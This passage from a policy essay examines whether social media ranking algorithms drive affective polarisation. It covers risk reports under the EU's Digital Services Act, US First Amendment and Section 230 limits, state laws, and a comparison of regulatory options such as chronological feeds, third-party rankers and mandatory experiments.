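In their risk reports, the platforms mostly treat civic discourse as a problem of misinformation, fake accounts and election interference. They write much less about whether ranking makes citizens dislike each other. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, addressed that question elsewhere when the first results of the 2020 experiments came out, arguing that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone caused harmful affective polarisation. The experiments support this for the changes they tested over three months, but they do not show that the platforms have no effect.

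TikTok's 2025 report comes closest to acknowledging a filter bubble. In it, TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, according to Isola (2026) in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. TikTok discusses this as a matter of well-being. It puts repeated exposure in a broad category of "online engagement risks" and rates the whole category together, as "medium-high" risk before safeguards and "medium" after them.

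Isola criticises the evidence for the lower rating. TikTok cites its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion is meant for videos that break no rules. Even if TikTok removed twice as many forbidden videos, a user could still receive five permitted ones on the same theme.

Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X did not mention Grok as a potential risk in any of its three annual reports, although it had built the chatbot into its service. Users later generated at least 23,000 sexualised images of children with Grok. Vergnolle doubts that self-assessment can work if platforms choose which of their services to assess.

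In March 2025, European civil society groups made a related complaint that platforms had focused in the first reports on what users post and given too little attention to risks from their own design.

A useful report on polarisation would have to measure it, which counts of deleted accounts do not do. A platform could publish the share of hostile posts in its ranked feed and in a chronological one, as Milli and colleagues did for Twitter. It could also survey users randomly assigned to different feeds.

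### The First Amendment and Section 230

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to counter what supporters saw as social media platforms' bias against conservatives. Texas barred the largest platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Florida limited platforms' ability to demote posts by or about political candidates and required platforms to let users choose chronological order instead of ranking. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged both laws.

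In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of opinions.

Courts could also strike down a law against polarisation on this reasoning. A rule to demote hostile posts about the other party would restrict posts based on what they say, and courts usually uphold such rules only if the government has a compelling reason and restricts no more speech than necessary. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the studies California relied on did not prove that the games caused harm and found only small effects.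 Field experiments on feeds are better evidence of causation, but a change of one or two degrees on a feeling thermometer would still be a weak basis for restricting speech.

The Court expressly left open whether the same protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, without any content standards of the platform's own. Such feeds might have less protection. Real feeds usually combine engagement-based ranking with content standards, because platforms also demote spam and graphic violence. If the distinction survives, it could give platforms an odd incentive to build more of their own opinions into the ranking to strengthen their legal position.

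The other obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. It clearly protects a platform for hosting a defamatory post, but its protection for recommending one is disputed. The Supreme Court avoided the question in 2023.

Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendations. In 2024, one court allowed a lawsuit over the death of a ten-year-old girl after TikTok recommended videos of a "blackout challenge" to her. The court reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own expression, as *Moody* suggests, Section 230 does not cover it. In 2025, another court rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston, because the claim treated Facebook as a publisher. Even if Section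 230 did not apply, someone suing over polarisation would still need to prove that the feed caused a particular injury.

### What states have tried

States have had more success with rules that protect children and do not depend on a post's viewpoint. California passed a law in 2024 that bans platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", meaning most feeds personalised with their data, unless a parent agrees. In September 2025 an appeals court refused to block most of it. New York passed a similar law in 2024. These laws could reduce minors' exposure to hostile posts, but that is not their aim, and they do not affect adults' feeds.

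Even disclosure rules can fail in court. California required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. An appeals court blocked the requirements in 2024 because they probably forced companies to state opinions on controversial subjects. A rule requiring plain facts, such as how much a reply counts in the ranking, would be easier to defend. Minnesota took roughly this approach in a 2024 law requiring platforms to publish information about how their ranking works.

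Lawsuits by US states can also change a platform's design. TikTok recently reached a settlement in Alabama, although EU officials told Martin that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender system as their own case.

### Comparing the policy options

The main proposals differ in who controls the ranking, and two of them leave it unchanged.

| Option | What it would change | Main weakness |
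|---|---|---|
| Chronological default | Predicted engagement no longer orders the feed unless the user asks for it | Favours people who post often |
| Choice of third-party rankers | Users can replace the platform's ranking with someone else's | The most partisan users may choose partisan rankers |
| Ranking by stated preference | What users say they want counts for more than what they click or watch | People may say they want only their own side |
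| Bridging-based ranking | Posts that both sides like move up | Can bury unpopular but important views |
| Mandatory experiments | The public learns what a ranking change does to users | Some users get a worse feed during the test |
| Data access for researchers | Outsiders can check what platforms show and claim | Rarely establishes causes without an experiment |

A chronological default would be simple to enforce and would affect many more people than the option under Article 38, because most users never change their settings. But chronological feeds did not reduce affective polarisation in the experiments on Facebook and X. They also give more space to accounts that post often. If a user follows a commentator who posts 40 times a day and 20 friends who each post once a day, the commentator's posts make up two-thirds of the feed.

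In 2020, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed a market in third-party rankers, which they call "middleware". The social network Bluesky already lets users choose feeds that other people have built. On a larger platform, a newspaper or a church might offer a feed. Stray and colleagues' browser extension shows that outsiders can re-rank the feeds of major platforms, at least on desktop computers. An outside ranker would need access to posts that friends shared only with the user, so privacy law would have to cover it. Competition would reduce the power of any one company, but people who enjoy political fights are unlikely to choose a calmer feed.

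A regulator can require platforms to give weight to users' stated preferences without judging any post, as the Commission is now asking TikTok to do. When Milli and colleagues ranked Twitter posts by stated preferences, users saw less anger and hostility, but also less criticism of their own side. Bridging-based ranking targets polarisation more directly, though the effects measured so far are small. It would also be the hardest option to impose in the United States, because the law would require platforms to promote certain kinds of opinion.

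Mandatory experiments would fill the largest gap in the evidence. A regulator could require a platform to change its ranking for whole communities for a year and publish the results. EU regulators might already have this power, because Article 35 of the Digital Services Act lists testing algorithms among the measures a platform can take.

Platforms already run such tests privately, and not always safely. According to Bloomberg reporting that Martin cites, an internal review found that TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10% of its users, who served as a control group. The group included a 16-year-old boy who killed himself in 2022 after the app showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This does not prove that the missing changes caused his death, but it is a strong reason to require ethical review, special protection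 for minors and a rule for stopping a test early.

Data access is the least intrusive option and makes the others easier to evaluate. Researchers could use Article 40 to request the results of experiments a platform has already run, which would be quicker than waiting for new ones.

### Whether governments could use such rules to shape political speech

Critics fear that a duty to reduce polarisation would let officials decide which political speech is too divisive. A government could call angry posts about corruption harmful to civic discourse and press platforms to demote them. It might never need to issue a fine, because a company facing a penalty of 6% of its turnover has good reason to comply quietly.

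Hostility is also difficult to define neutrally. Piccardi and colleagues' list of hostile or antidemocratic features includes support for undemocratic candidates. That category is reasonable for research, but a governing party could apply it to the opposition.

Even a rule made in good faith could favour the status quo. In a 1964 Gallup poll, most Americans said that mass demonstrations would hurt the cause of racial equality. A feed that promoted only posts with broad approval would probably have shown people fewer posts from the civil rights movement.

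Supporters of regulation reply that no ranking is neutral. Engagement-based ranking already favours some political speech, and one owner can change it for millions of people without explaining why. This is a good argument against leaving the power entirely with companies, but it does not show that the power would be safer with a government. A user who dislikes X's ranking can leave X, whereas a legal rule would cover every large platform at once.

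Many of the options do not require officials to judge speech. A regulator can require platforms to share data, run experiments or offer users a choice of ranking systems without deciding which posts are divisive. These rules can still shift the political balance of a feed, as chronological ranking did on X, but officials would find it harder to aim them at a particular opinion.

The DSA has some protections of its own. Platforms must consider freedom of expression when they choose measures under Article 35, and they can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. Regnier said the Romanian investigation was not meant to decide who should win an election. However, "civic discourse" is a vague term, and the Commission is a political body as well as an enforcer. Vergnolle notes that it is also under intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement. Politics could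 therefore lead it to enforce the law too little or too much. Publishing its evidence and test methods once a case is over would make either easier to detect.
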